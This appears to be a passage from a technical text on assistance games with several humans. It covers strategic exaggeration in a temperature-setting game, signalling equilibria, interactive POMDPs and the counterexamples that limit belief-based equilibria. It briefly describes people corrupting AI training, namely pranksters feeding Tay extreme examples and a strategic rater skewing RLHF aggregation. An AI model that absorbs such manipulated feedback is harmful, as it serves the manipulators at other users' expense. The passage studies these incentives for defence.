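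One test of the method used a grid world with two goals. The first principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The second wanted goal 2 and believed that a move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where every move succeeded, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8, so eight in a row raise them about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero at once because that principal had considered failure impossible.

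Different priors therefore still leave a single decision problem, but only as long as everyone keeps to the agreement. Desai and colleagues worried that the losing side might want to stop cooperating, and they used simulations to estimate how much reward it would expect at each stage. In the world without slips, the second principal would remain optimistic until the robot turned, and then its expected reward would fall sharply. From then on, it would have a reason to interfere if it could.

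In negotiable reinforcement learning, the principals choose a policy and then leave the machine to carry it out. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the system, and Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs and utilities as an unsolved problem. Both problems arise in an assistance game.

### The temperature game

A small game shows why the humans may not cooperate with the planner. Two housemates have favourite temperatures θ_1 and θ_2, on a scale from 0 (the coolest setting) to 1 (the warmest). Each value is drawn independently and uniformly from this range. Each housemate knows their own θ_i and reports a number r_i between 0 and 1. The assistant then sets the temperature x. Housemate i receives a payoff of −(x − θ_i)², and the assistant maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

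A planner who knew both preferences would choose the midpoint, x = (θ_1 + θ_2)/2. Each housemate would then be half the gap away from their favourite, so the total loss would be (θ_1 − θ_2)²/2. The squared gap between two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the expected total loss is 1/12. The assistant can achieve this if both housemates report truthfully and it sets x to the average of their reports.

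Suppose that the assistant does believe the reports. Human 1 doesn't know θ_2, but expects an honest housemate's report to average 1/2, so the temperature will average r_1/2 + 1/4. The uncertainty about θ_2 adds a loss that human 1 can't influence. The best human 1 can do is to make the average temperature equal to θ_1, which requires the report

r_1 = 2θ_1 − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

A human whose favourite is 0.6 will therefore report 0.7, because that leads to an average temperature of 0.6, while an honest report would lead to 0.55. Anyone whose favourite is above 0.75 reports 1, and anyone whose favourite is below 0.25 reports 0.

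Exaggerated reports still average 1/2, so human 1's best report is the same whether or not the other housemate exaggerates. The expected losses, written in ninety-sixths, are:

| Reports | Human 1's loss | Human 2's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4/96 | 4/96 | 8/96 |
| Only human 1 exaggerates | 3/96 | 6/96 | 9/96 |
| Both exaggerate | 5/96 | 5/96 | 10/96 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each housemate does better by exaggerating, no matter what the other does, but when both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

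The planner's optimum is therefore not an equilibrium, and encoding the reports differently wouldn't make it one. Whatever signals the housemates use, the optimum requires the assistant to choose the midpoint for almost every pair of preferences, so a housemate at 0.6 can always send the signal meant for someone at 0.7. An assistant that expects exaggeration can discount the reports, but the housemates will adjust to that too, and what they can still convey depends on the equilibria of the game with messages.

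### More people, more exaggeration

The incentive to exaggerate is stronger in a larger household. If the assistant averages N reports, changing one report moves the temperature by only 1/N of that change, and the best report for human 1 becomes 1/2 + N(θ_1 − 1/2), again cut off at 0 and 1. With ten housemates, everyone whose favourite temperature lies outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55 would report an extreme.

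Fickinger and colleagues derive a similar rule for demonstrations in their December paper. They consider a robot that fits one reward function to everyone's demonstrations by matching the average features of the paths, such as how often a path crosses a certain kind of cell. A strategic demonstrator should aim for N times the features they want from the robot, minus the sum of the features in everyone else's demonstrations. The paper shows that the best such demonstration can be found in polynomial time. It also mentions Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which pranksters trained to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

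The problem also affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse methods that combine the judgements of people with different preferences. For one method, they construct a case where a single strategic person reduces average welfare almost to zero. This person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how often real raters behave this way.

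### What one human would do

If human 2 moves out of the house, human 1 no longer has an incentive to misreport. The assistant sets x = r_1, so an honest report gives human 1 a loss of 0, the lowest possible. The best joint policy is an equilibrium again, as it always is with a shared payoff.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mention that in games with a common payoff, the best equilibrium is also what either player would aim for if they could commit to a strategy first, so it makes no difference who leads. In the temperature game, where the payoffs differ, human 1 would choose x = θ_1 for the household, human 2 would choose x = θ_2, and the assistant would choose the midpoint.

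### Why a benevolent assistant doesn't remove the conflict

Even though the assistant cares about both housemates, one can gain at the other's expense by exaggerating, because neither housemate's own payoff is the sum that the assistant maximizes. When only human 1 exaggerates, human 1 gains 1/96 and human 2 loses 2/96. The assistant would prefer to prevent this, but it has to act on what the housemates tell it. The exaggeration works only because the assistant cares about human 1's comfort, since it would otherwise ignore the report.

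The conflict would disappear if the housemates cared enough about each other's losses. Suppose human 1 gives their housemate's loss λ times the weight of their own. Their best report is then 1/2 + 2(θ_1 − 1/2)/(1 + λ), with the usual cut-offs. This gives the selfish report at λ = 0 and the truth at λ = 1. With θ_1 = 0.6 and λ = 1/2, human 1 still exaggerates, reporting about 0.63.

A benevolent assistant could also commit to a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe such rules as menus. Each person faces a set of outcomes that depends only on the other people's reports, and the rule must give that person their favourite from the set. Averaging fails this test. If human 2 reports 0.5, human 1 can get any temperature from 0.25 to 0.75. If human 1 prefers 0.6, an honest report gives 0.55, while a report of 0.7 gives 0.6.

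One of the strategyproof rules they study is random dictatorship, in which the assistant does what one randomly chosen person wants. In the temperature game, nobody would have a reason to lie under this rule, but the expected total loss would be 1/6, or 16/96. That is twice the planner's loss, and more than the 10/96 that results when both housemates exaggerate to an assistant that believes them. The expected loss would be the same if the assistant ignored the housemates and always chose 0.5.

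Random dictatorship is an especially wasteful rule for a single dial, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that ensuring no one gains by misreporting can reduce welfare in general. Without further assumptions, any such strategyproof RLHF method for k people achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed person or choose between only two fixed options. Following one person can be terrible for everyone else, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad. They also propose a method that uses the median of people's estimated preferences, which is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and judgements grow, but requires the available policies to cover every combination of feature values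 within a given range.

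## Why the assistant's belief comes to depend on strategy

In the temperature game, an assistant can correctly discount exaggerated reports only if it knows how much people exaggerate. The reduction to a POMDP avoids this difficulty with its fourth premise, that everybody knows the prescriptions in use. That premise is much harder to defend when the humans have different payoffs.

### One action, several beliefs

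Suppose Ann likes a cool room and Ben likes a warm one. Everyone knows that a cool room is worth 5 to Ann. Ben is equally likely to be keen, in which case a warm room is worth 7 to him, or mild, in which case it is worth 1, and only Ben knows which he is. Ben can first demonstrate a wish for warmth by turning up the dial, but the effort lowers his payoff by 0.5. The assistant then makes the room warm or cool for the winter to maximise the sum of their payoffs. If p is the probability that Ben is keen, a warm room has an expected value of 1 + 6p, so the assistant should choose warmth only if p is at least 2/3.

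Ben turns up the dial. What should the assistant believe? If a keen Ben always does this and a mild Ben does it with probability q, Bayes' rule gives p = 1/(1 + q). The same movement of the dial can therefore mean very different things:

| Who turns up the dial | Probability that Ben is keen, after a turned dial |
|---|---|
| Only a keen Ben | 1 |
| A keen Ben always, a mild Ben half the time | 2/3 |
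| A keen Ben and a mild Ben alike | 1/2 |
| Only a mild Ben | 0 |

In an ordinary POMDP, the decision maker's policy doesn't change what a sensor reading implies about the hidden state. A reading of "left" from the 85% sensor supports the left room equally strongly whatever the decision maker is planning. The policy affects which actions the decision maker takes, but once those actions are recorded, it adds no further information about the hidden state. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, stress that compressing a history into a belief this way doesn't depend on strategy when there is one decision maker, but may when there are several.

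Nayyar and colleagues, in their paper on Nash equilibria, write the general update for two players as

π_{t+1} = F(π_t, γ¹_t, γ²_t, z_{t+1})

Here π_t is the common belief at step t, γ¹_t and γ²_t are the two players' prescriptions, and z_{t+1} is the information that has just become public. F is a fixed function that applies Bayes' rule. In the example, z is the turned dial, and Ben's prescription determines which row of the table applies.

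In some games the prescriptions drop out of this formula, making the belief strategy-independent. This happens, for example, if the players publish all their observations and actions one step later, because the information behind an action is already public by the time anyone could draw an inference from the action. Nayyar and colleagues point out that strategy independence can fail with a longer delay. In an assistance game, nobody ever publishes θ_i, so it fails as soon as someone's action depends on θ_i. Recent work still commonly assumes strategy independence. *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025), for instance, assumes it for a designer who sends messages to two agents.

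Economists call an action signalling when it reveals private information that others then use. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) explain when to expect signalling by looking at whose future payoffs depend on the information. Ben's preference matters to him and to the assistant, whose objective includes his comfort. It doesn't directly affect Ann's payoff, but in a longer game she would still want to know it to predict what Ben will do with the dial tomorrow. Signalling disappears if the information no longer matters to anyone after one step, but a lasting preference continues to matter.

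### The belief and the rule have to fit each other

The assistant can't assume that only a keen Ben turns up the dial. If it did, it would warm the room whenever the dial was turned up, and a mild Ben would turn it up too, gaining 1 for an effort of 0.5. But if the assistant expects both kinds of Ben to turn up the dial, its belief stays at 1/2 and it keeps the room cool. The effort is then wasted, so neither kind should turn it up.

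In an intermediate equilibrium, a keen Ben always turns up the dial and a mild Ben does so half the time, so the assistant's belief after seeing the dial turned up is exactly 2/3. Warm and cool then give the same expected sum, and the assistant chooses each with probability 1/2. A mild Ben gains 0.5 on average from the assistant's choice but loses 0.5 by turning up the dial, so he is willing to randomise. A keen Ben expects 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.

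One can't compute the belief of 2/3 before knowing Ben's rule, or justify Ben's rule before knowing how the assistant will interpret the dial. Ouyang and colleagues identify this circular dependence as the main obstacle to computing equilibria when players signal. They use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies strategies and beliefs together. At every point in the game, each player's strategy must be best given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it gives an answer.

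Bayes' rule does not always determine the assistant's belief. In another equilibrium of the same game, neither kind of Ben touches the dial and the room stays cool. If Ben did turn it up, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, so the equilibrium has to specify what the assistant would believe. Any probability below 2/3 works, because the assistant would still choose a cool room and Ben would have no reason to turn the dial up. The expected total payoff is 5, compared with 4.625 in the equilibrium where Ben signals, because signalling takes effort and does not improve the assistant's decision on average.

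The same circularity arises in poker. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a player holds a jack, queen or king and may check (decline to bet). If the player always checks with a jack or queen but checks with a king two-thirds of the time, then after a check the probabilities of the three cards are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If the player always checked with every card, each probability would stay at one third. To calculate these probabilities, a program needs the players' strategies as well as the rules of poker and the betting record.

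Because of this circularity, Ben's expected payoff also depends on what he would have done if his preferences were different. A keen Ben could expect 6.5 if the assistant knew that a mild Ben would never turn up the dial. He expects only 3 because a mild Ben sometimes would turn it up, even though Ben is actually keen.

### A secret change of rule

In an equilibrium, the assistant's belief is right on average, because each player follows the strategy the others expect. But checking that a set of strategies is an equilibrium means working out what each player could gain by deviating, and during a deviation the assistant's belief can be wrong.

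Nayyar and colleagues study this by giving each player a separate imagined planner. Like the coordinator, each planner sees only public information and chooses a prescription for its player. But each planner tries to maximize its own player's payoff, and the planners can't see each other's prescriptions, only the resulting actions.

Suppose everyone expects the rule "turn up the dial only if keen", but Ben's planner has secretly switched to "always turn it up". After Ben turns up the dial, the others calculate that he is keen with probability 1. Call this conjectured belief π. The true common belief, π*, is calculated from the same public history but with the rule Ben is using, so the probability that he is keen is still 1/2. Ben's planner can compute both beliefs because it has access to both rules.

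Nayyar and colleagues show that the planner's best response in general takes the form

γ²_t = ψ*(π*_t, π_t)

The planner needs π to predict how the others will act, and π* to judge what is probably true.

To see why both can matter, suppose Ann's feelings are private too. She likes a cool room either strongly or weakly, each with probability 1/2, and there is an 80% chance that her feelings match Ben's in strength. Ben is mild but turns up the dial, which the others expect only a keen Ben to do. Under π, Ben is certainly keen, so Ann's feelings are strong with probability 0.8. But Ben knows he is mild, so he should think her feelings are strong with probability only 0.2. He can't recover that number from π, which gives a mild Ben probability zero, but he can recover it from π*, which still includes that possibility.

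This dependence on strategy undermines the use of the common belief to find equilibria. Nayyar and colleagues prove that, when beliefs are strategy-independent, if one planner chooses prescriptions from the common belief alone, the other can do so too without lowering its payoff. The set of such strategies is then closed under best response, so one can look for equilibria inside it. Without strategy-independence, a best response may need π* as well as π, so it may fall outside the set.

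If Ann's and Ben's preferences are independent, part of the complication goes away. Ouyang and colleagues prove, for a model with independent private states and public actions, that a player's belief about the others doesn't depend on the player's own strategy. Ben therefore learns the same things about Ann whether or not he misleads her, and he can plan using only his own preference and π. But π is now only the assistant's conclusion about whether Ben is keen, not the probability that he is keen given how he really behaves. Ben can change that conclusion by turning the dial.

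### Why this doesn't stop a team

Members of a team can't see each other's prescriptions either, and their beliefs depend on strategy in the same way. Nayyar and colleagues nevertheless find an optimal team strategy without assuming strategy-independence. Their argument temporarily gives the planners more information than they have:

1. Replace the players with planners who all have the same payoff.
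2. Let every planner see all past prescriptions. Extra information can't lower the best payoff the team can achieve, and every planner can now compute the true common belief.
3. Solve this easier problem by working backwards from the last step. The solution gives the best prescriptions for each possible belief.
4. Hide the prescriptions again. Each planner now calculates what the others' prescriptions must have been according to the solution, instead of observing them.

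If everyone follows the solution, the calculated prescriptions match the real ones, so the team earns the same payoff as before. No strategy could earn more even with the extra information, so the solution is optimal.

The argument breaks down at step 4 when the players have different payoffs. Let σ be a pair of strategies that read the past prescriptions, and σ̂ the corresponding pair that calculates them. Both pairs give every player the same payoff when everyone follows them:

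V_i(σ_1, σ_2) = V_i(σ̂_1, σ̂_2)

But if player 2 switches to some other strategy ρ_2, it is possible that

V_2(σ_1, ρ_2) ≠ V_2(σ̂_1, ρ_2)

With σ_1, player 1 sees player 2 switch rules and revises the belief correctly, but with σ̂_1, player 1 keeps calculating the belief from the old rule. A switch that would be unprofitable if player 1 saw it may therefore become profitable, so an equilibrium of the easier game need not be an equilibrium of the original one.

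The table below shows the difference in the dial game. In the "visible" columns, the assistant sees which rule Ben follows, including what he would have done as the other type. In the "hidden" columns, it always assumes that only a keen Ben turns up the dial. The figures are averages over the two types, and the total includes Ann's payoff.

| Ben's rule | Ben, visible | Ben, hidden | Total, visible | Total, hidden |
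|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up only if keen | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Always turn up | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Never turn up | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Turn up only if mild | 3.25 | 0.25 | 5.75 | 2.75 |

If the assistant can see Ben's rule, he can do no better than to turn up the dial only when he is keen. If he always turned it up, the assistant would see that the dial was uninformative and keep the room cool. When the rule is hidden, always turning up the dial raises Ben's payoff from 3.25 to 3.5. The first row is the same in both cases, but it only shows what happens when Ben follows the expected rule.

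If Ben cared about the total instead, he would have no reason to make a hidden switch, because none raises the total above 5.75 (see the last two columns). The same deviations are possible in the team and would misinform the assistant just as badly, but they only hurt the person who makes them.

### What Ann thinks Ben thinks

So far, the assistant has only needed a belief about Ben's preference and his rule. In a longer game, Ben's behaviour also depends on what he expects Ann to do, which depends on what he thinks she wants and believes about him. To predict Ben, Ann therefore needs a belief about his beliefs, including his beliefs about hers. Garrido-Merchán attributes this difficulty to private histories, since each player has to predict actions that depend on a history only the other has seen.

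The standard way to stop this regress is the notion of a "type", which *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits to the economist John Harsanyi. A player's type includes everything private that affects the player's decisions, including beliefs about the other players' types. One usually also assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probability distribution over all the types. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) formally states this assumption, also known as the Harsanyi doctrine. In an assistance game, θ_i is human i's type and P_0 is the common prior.

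In the version of the example with matching feelings, Ann thinks Ben is keen with probability 0.8 if her own feelings are strong. She knows that a keen Ben would assign probability 0.8 to her feelings being strong, and a mild Ben would assign 0.2. So she expects the probability Ben assigns to her strong feelings to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. The same joint distribution over four pairs of types also determines what Ben thinks Ann thinks Ben thinks, and so on for every further level.

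However, a common prior only determines what people believe before anyone acts. Suppose Ann has strong feelings and sees Ben turn up the dial. She should be certain that he is keen if only a keen Ben would do that, but should still put the probability at 0.8 if a mild Ben would do it too. Harsanyi's types make these beliefs manageable once the strategies are known, but they don't determine the strategies.

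*Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (2026) proposes another representation. In poker, it would describe how each player's belief about the order of the shuffled deck depends on the true order. Combining these relationships gives beliefs about beliefs without listing them level by level. The equilibrium is still a set of strategies and beliefs that must be consistent with each other.

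The higher levels sometimes matter little. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, simulate one spacecraft chasing another when each has only its own noisy measurements. They begin with an evader that does nothing, and the pursuer's best response is to estimate the positions and velocities. The evader then responds by estimating these and also the pursuer's estimate. The pursuer then has to estimate the evader's larger set of estimates, and so on without end. Each response adds another block of numbers to the belief, but in the simulation the value of the game settled after a few rounds. The researchers attribute this to an opponent's higher-order beliefs being hard to observe or influence.

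This is encouraging, but the two spacecraft know each other's payoffs exactly, whereas uncertainty about payoffs is the defining feature of an assistance game. Guan and colleagues warn that a player unsure about such a parameter would need a separate hierarchy of beliefs for every possible value, and they leave that problem to future work.

### Cutting the hierarchy short

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) takes one player's point of view and stops the hierarchy at a chosen level. The hidden state in its model, called an interactive POMDP, contains the state of the world and a model of the other player, which can include that player's preferences and beliefs.

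Each level builds on the ones below it. A level-0 player treats the other's actions as random noise and solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 player has beliefs about the world and about which level-0 player it faces. It can calculate what each possible level-0 player would do, so its own problem can also be solved as a POMDP. A level-2 player does the same with models up to level 1. If there are at most M models at each level, solving level l takes on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

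One example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1 but gives the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, the tiger's position is redrawn at random whenever either player opens a door, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. A level-0 player accounts for this by assuming a fixed chance that a door opens. A level-1 player can do better by considering what the other player has probably heard and when that would lead them to open a door. It also hears creaks, which are evidence of the other player's actions.

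An interactive POMDP gives the problem a single decision maker again, and it removes the circle between beliefs and strategies because each level depends only on the levels below it. But the resulting beliefs and strategies depend on where the hierarchy starts and stops. Suppose an assistant at the bottom takes a turned dial at face value and becomes certain that Ben is keen. If Ben models this assistant, he will always turn up the dial, even if he is mild. An assistant that models this Ben will stay at a probability of 1/2 and keep the room cool. If Ben models that assistant, he will leave the dial alone. Neither assistant reaches the belief of 2/3 from the equilibrium in which Ben signals.

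Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a player who reasons to a finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Without the limit, a perfectly rational player would have to model the other player's model of itself, and this self-reference makes the exact solution impossible to compute in general. Their method still avoids two drawbacks of equilibria: a game may have several, and an equilibrium doesn't specify how to act when others depart from it.

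Approximation can reduce the computation needed. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at each level with random samples and updates the samples as new observations arrive. This makes the large space of beliefs easier to handle, but not the large space of possible policies.

### A single human shapes the belief too

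One could object that all of this also happens with a single human. In the game with paperclips and staples, the human also chooses an action partly for its effect on the robot's belief. If the human makes one item of each kind, what the robot learns about θ depends on whether it expects an isolated expert or a human who teaches, as in the best equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. The kitchen robot that Malik and colleagues studied also has to know the human's rule before it can learn anything from a pause.

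The objection is right that the belief depends on strategy in both games, but the games differ in what the human wants the robot to believe. The human with θ = 0.49 avoids making two staples because the robot would then badly underestimate θ. If the human makes one paperclip and one staple instead, the robot makes the same choice it would make if it knew θ exactly.

A mild Ben, in contrast, wants the assistant to believe that he is keen because this belief changes its decision. If the assistant learned the truth, it would make the room cool again. When a human and a robot share a payoff, the human has no reason to cause such a mistake, since whatever the robot loses, the human loses too.

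Even when people's payoffs differ, misleading the assistant isn't always worthwhile. If turning up the dial lowered Ben's payoff by 2 instead of 0.5, a mild Ben would end up worse off however the assistant responded, while a keen Ben could still gain 5. The assistant could then safely conclude that Ben is keen if he turned up the dial. Fickinger and colleagues use a similar effect in their December paper, where the humans' demonstrations also earn them rewards. They show that demonstrations straightforwardly reveal people's preferences if people obtain a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions, because they would then lose more by giving a misleading demonstration than they could gain from the robot.

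## Which equilibria exist, and when beliefs are enough to describe them

Although beliefs and strategies depend on each other, an assistance game with several humans always has an equilibrium if the numbers of states, actions, possible preferences and steps are all finite. The players may have to randomise or remember everything that has happened. Such games can therefore lack an optimal policy only in two narrower senses. There may be no joint policy that every human likes best, as in the temperature game. There may also be no equilibrium in which the players use only the common belief and their private information, although these are always enough for a team.

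### Finite games always have an equilibrium

In a finite game, each player has a finite number of complete plans, each of which gives an action for every history the player might see. We could therefore, in principle, write the game as a table with the players' plans along the sides and their payoffs in the cells. Nash's theorem guarantees that every such table has an equilibrium if the players can choose among their plans at random.

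If the players don't randomise, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose one of two rooms. Ben wants to be in the same room as Ann, and Ann wants to be alone. Whichever rooms they choose, one of them would rather switch. In the only equilibrium, both choose each room with probability 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium of the table can still include foolish behaviour after events that never happen in equilibrium, where Bayes' rule is undefined. Ouyang and colleagues point out that finite dynamic games also have a sequential equilibrium, which rules this out. To find one, we assume that every player chooses every action with at least a tiny probability. Every history then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always works. A sequential equilibrium uses the strategies and beliefs that remain as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

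These results allow strategies that use the full history, but such strategies quickly become impractical. If two housemates and an assistant each have three ways to move the dial, there are 27^10, or about 206 trillion, possible records of the first ten steps. A strategy for the eleventh step needs an entry for each one. A belief over 25 combinations of preferences would be much easier to handle.

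### When the common belief is enough

Call an equilibrium belief-based if each player's action depends only on the common belief and that player's private information. (The literature uses longer names, such as "common information based Markov perfect equilibrium".) Nayyar and colleagues prove that every finite game in their model has a belief-based equilibrium if beliefs are strategy-independent. Their proof also shows how to find one by working backwards:

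1. Take each belief the players could hold at the last step. Solve the one-step game in which chance draws the state and the private information from that belief and everyone then acts once. This game is finite, so it has an equilibrium. Record what each player expects to get.
2. Go back one step. For each possible belief, solve another one-step game, in which the payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the recorded value of whatever belief comes next.
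3. Repeat until the first step.

They illustrate this with a game of two steps in which the players minimise costs and the state is 0 or 1. Player 1 sees the state, while player 2 has a sensor that is right two-thirds of the time. After each step, the players share everything they saw and did. The probability that the next state is 1 depends only on this shared record:

| What happened at the first step | Probability that the next state is 1 |
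|---|---|
| The state was 0 and the players chose the same action | 3/4 |
| The state was 1 and the players chose the same action | 1/2 |
| The players chose different actions | 3/5 |

Calculating these numbers does not require knowing the players' rules. At the last step, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose action 1 whatever they have seen. Player 1's expected cost is then the probability in the table, and player 2's is zero. Adding these costs to the first step gives a new one-step game, which has an equilibrium where each player chooses the opposite of what they see. Over the two steps, player 1's expected cost is 47/60 and player 2's is 1/3.

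The method needs strategy-independence because a player compares actions separately for each piece of private information. Ben can't do this in the dial game, because the value of his action when he is keen also depends on what he would do if he were mild.

An assistance game meets the condition if chance draws new preferences every morning independently of the old ones, even if nobody ever shares their private information. Yesterday's dial turns may then show what Ben wanted yesterday, but not what he wants today. Another case on Nayyar and colleagues' list doesn't help with fixed preferences. It covers hidden states that nobody controls, such as θ_i, but it requires that the shared information exclude the players' actions, which an assistant learns from.

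### A conjecture about signalling

Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to games with signalling, in which the belief does depend on strategy. Their players have independent private states and see one another's actions. Working backwards, one now has to find the strategies and the rule for updating beliefs together at each step. They prove that solving every step this way gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The two equilibria of the dial game with Ann and Ben have this form, since the assistant's choice depends only on how likely it thinks Ben is to be keen.

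But some steps might have no solution. The usual existence proofs require each player's expected payoff to be continuous in the strategies, and here it can jump.

Ouyang and colleagues show such a jump in a game between two devices that share a radio channel. Each device can store one data packet, and at every step a new one arrives with probability 1/2. If exactly one device transmits, the packet gets through and both devices earn 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and remain stored. A device whose store is full when a new packet arrives loses that packet, with a penalty of 2.

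Suppose that at the last step device 2 has a packet and device 1 has one with probability 1/2. In the equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues use, both devices transmit any packet they have if the common belief that device 2 has a packet is just below 2/3. Device 2's expected payoff is then 0, because it earns 1 if device 1 is empty and expects to lose 1 if they collide. At a belief of 2/3, device 1 stays silent and device 2 earns 1 for certain. A tiny change in device 2's rule at the first step can move the belief across this threshold and abruptly change the payoff.

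Ouyang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium where everyone ignores their private information exists in a narrower class of games. In these games, nobody controls the hidden states, and a player's private information doesn't affect that player's own payoff. Assistance games are outside this class because θ_i determines what human i wants. For their general model, Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that a belief-based equilibrium always exists.

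### A counterexample with a coin

The conjecture is false. Tang and colleagues report that an example in their 2023 work on games between teams disproved it, and in a later paper they work through a counterexample with only two moves.

The coin starts as heads or tails with equal probability, and only Alice can see it. She either leaves it as it is or turns it over. Bob sees which she does, but not the coin. He then calls "heads" or "tails", and pays Alice 2 if he correctly calls heads and 1 if he correctly calls tails. He also pays her a small bonus c if she left the coin alone. The game is zero-sum. The argument works for any c between 0 and 1/3, and the numbers below use c = 1/6.

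In equilibrium, Alice makes the coin end up heads with probability 1/3, whichever face it started with. If it starts as tails, she turns it over with probability 1/3, and if it starts as heads, she leaves it with probability 1/3. Bob then believes that the coin shows heads with probability 1/3, whether she left it or turned it. His expected loss is 2/3 for either call (2 × 1/3 or 1 × 2/3), so he is willing to randomise.

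But he has to randomise differently after the two moves. He calls heads with probability 1/2 if Alice turned the coin over, and with probability only 1/6 if she left it. Her expected payoffs are then:

| The coin starts as | Alice leaves it | Alice turns it over |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

For either starting face, Alice gets the same from both moves, so she is willing to randomise too. Her average payoff is 3/4.

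No other equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, Alice's equilibrium strategies are the ones that guarantee her the most against any reply. Her strategy here guarantees 3/4, and every other strategy guarantees less. If she always left the coin alone, for example, Bob could hold her to 2/3 by always calling tails. Since Alice has to randomise for both starting faces, Bob has to make her indifferent for both. Let β_turn and β_leave be the probabilities that he calls heads after each move. Then:

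2β_turn = c + 1 − β_leave (if the coin starts as tails)

c + 2β_leave = 1 − β_turn (if it starts as heads)

The only solution is β_turn = 1/3 + c and β_leave = 1/3 − c.

A belief-based strategy can't do this. Bob's belief about the coin is the same after both moves, so he would have to call heads with the same probability after each. If that probability were 1/3, Alice would expect 5/6 from leaving the coin and 2/3 from turning it over, whichever face it started with, so she would always leave it. Bob would then believe that the coin was heads with probability 1/2, and should always call tails. In the only equilibrium, Bob calls heads with different probabilities after the same belief, so the game has no belief-based equilibrium.

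Alice already has her bonus by the time Bob calls, and he can't change it. He takes it into account only because his calls have to make her indifferent in advance. Team members never have to do this, because they don't need to deter one another.

The coin game doesn't prove that belief-based equilibria can fail in an assistance game with fixed preferences, because Alice's move changes the hidden state, whereas nobody's action changes θ_i. If we treated the coin's starting face as Alice's fixed parameter, Bob would believe it had started as heads with probability 1/3 if she left it and 2/3 if she turned it over. This belief distinguishes the two moves, so he could use it to follow the equilibrium strategy. But since the coin game is a counterexample to the general conjecture, we can't rely on that conjecture to guarantee a belief-based equilibrium for fixed preferences and would need a separate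 argument.

### Two replacements for the belief

Tang and colleagues therefore look for summaries of the history that don't depend on strategy. Let K_i be a summary of what player i knows, which must be updatable using only its previous value and the latest information. They define two ways in which such a summary can be good enough.

The players' summaries K_1, …, K_N are **mutually sufficient** if, for every player i, K_i predicts that player's expected reward and next summary as accurately as the full history does whenever the others use only their summaries. A finite game with mutually sufficient summaries has at least one equilibrium in which all players use only their summaries. No player could gain even by switching to a strategy that uses the full history.

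A summary K_i is **unilaterally sufficient** if player i can rely on it whatever the others do. Let h_i be player i's full history, h_−i the other players' histories and x the hidden state. The condition is that their joint probability, given a value k_i of the summary, splits into two factors:

P(x, h_i, h_−i | k_i) = F(h_i | k_i) × Φ(x, h_−i | k_i)

F may depend on player i's own strategy but not on the others', and Φ may depend on the others' strategies but not on player i's. Given K_i, player i therefore learns nothing more about the state or the other players from the information K_i omits. Player i could still base its actions on that information, but only as a source of private randomness. Tang and colleagues show that player i can randomise directly instead without changing anyone's payoff. So if every player has a unilaterally sufficient summary, equilibria that use only these summaries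 achieve all the payoffs that any equilibrium can.

Summaries that meet only the weaker condition can lose some of these payoffs. In another of their examples, Alice can take 1 from Bob or take nothing. Bob sees what she did and then either gives her a reward of 1 or imposes a penalty of 1. Neither choice affects his own payoff, so he can choose just as well without remembering Alice's move. An empty summary is therefore enough for him, and the summaries are mutually sufficient. But if he forgets her move, Alice will take the 1, and Bob ends up with −1. If he remembers it, there is another equilibrium in which he rewards her for taking nothing and penalises her for taking the 1, so she takes nothing and he ends up with 0.

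Ouyang and colleagues describe the same effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nothing is hidden and the game never changes, so there is no belief to update, and players who ignore the past must defect every time in equilibrium. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier, players who remember past moves can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection. This works if the game has no last round and the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, since cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). For housemates, a summary that drops old dial turns could likewise remove the threats that keep them honest.

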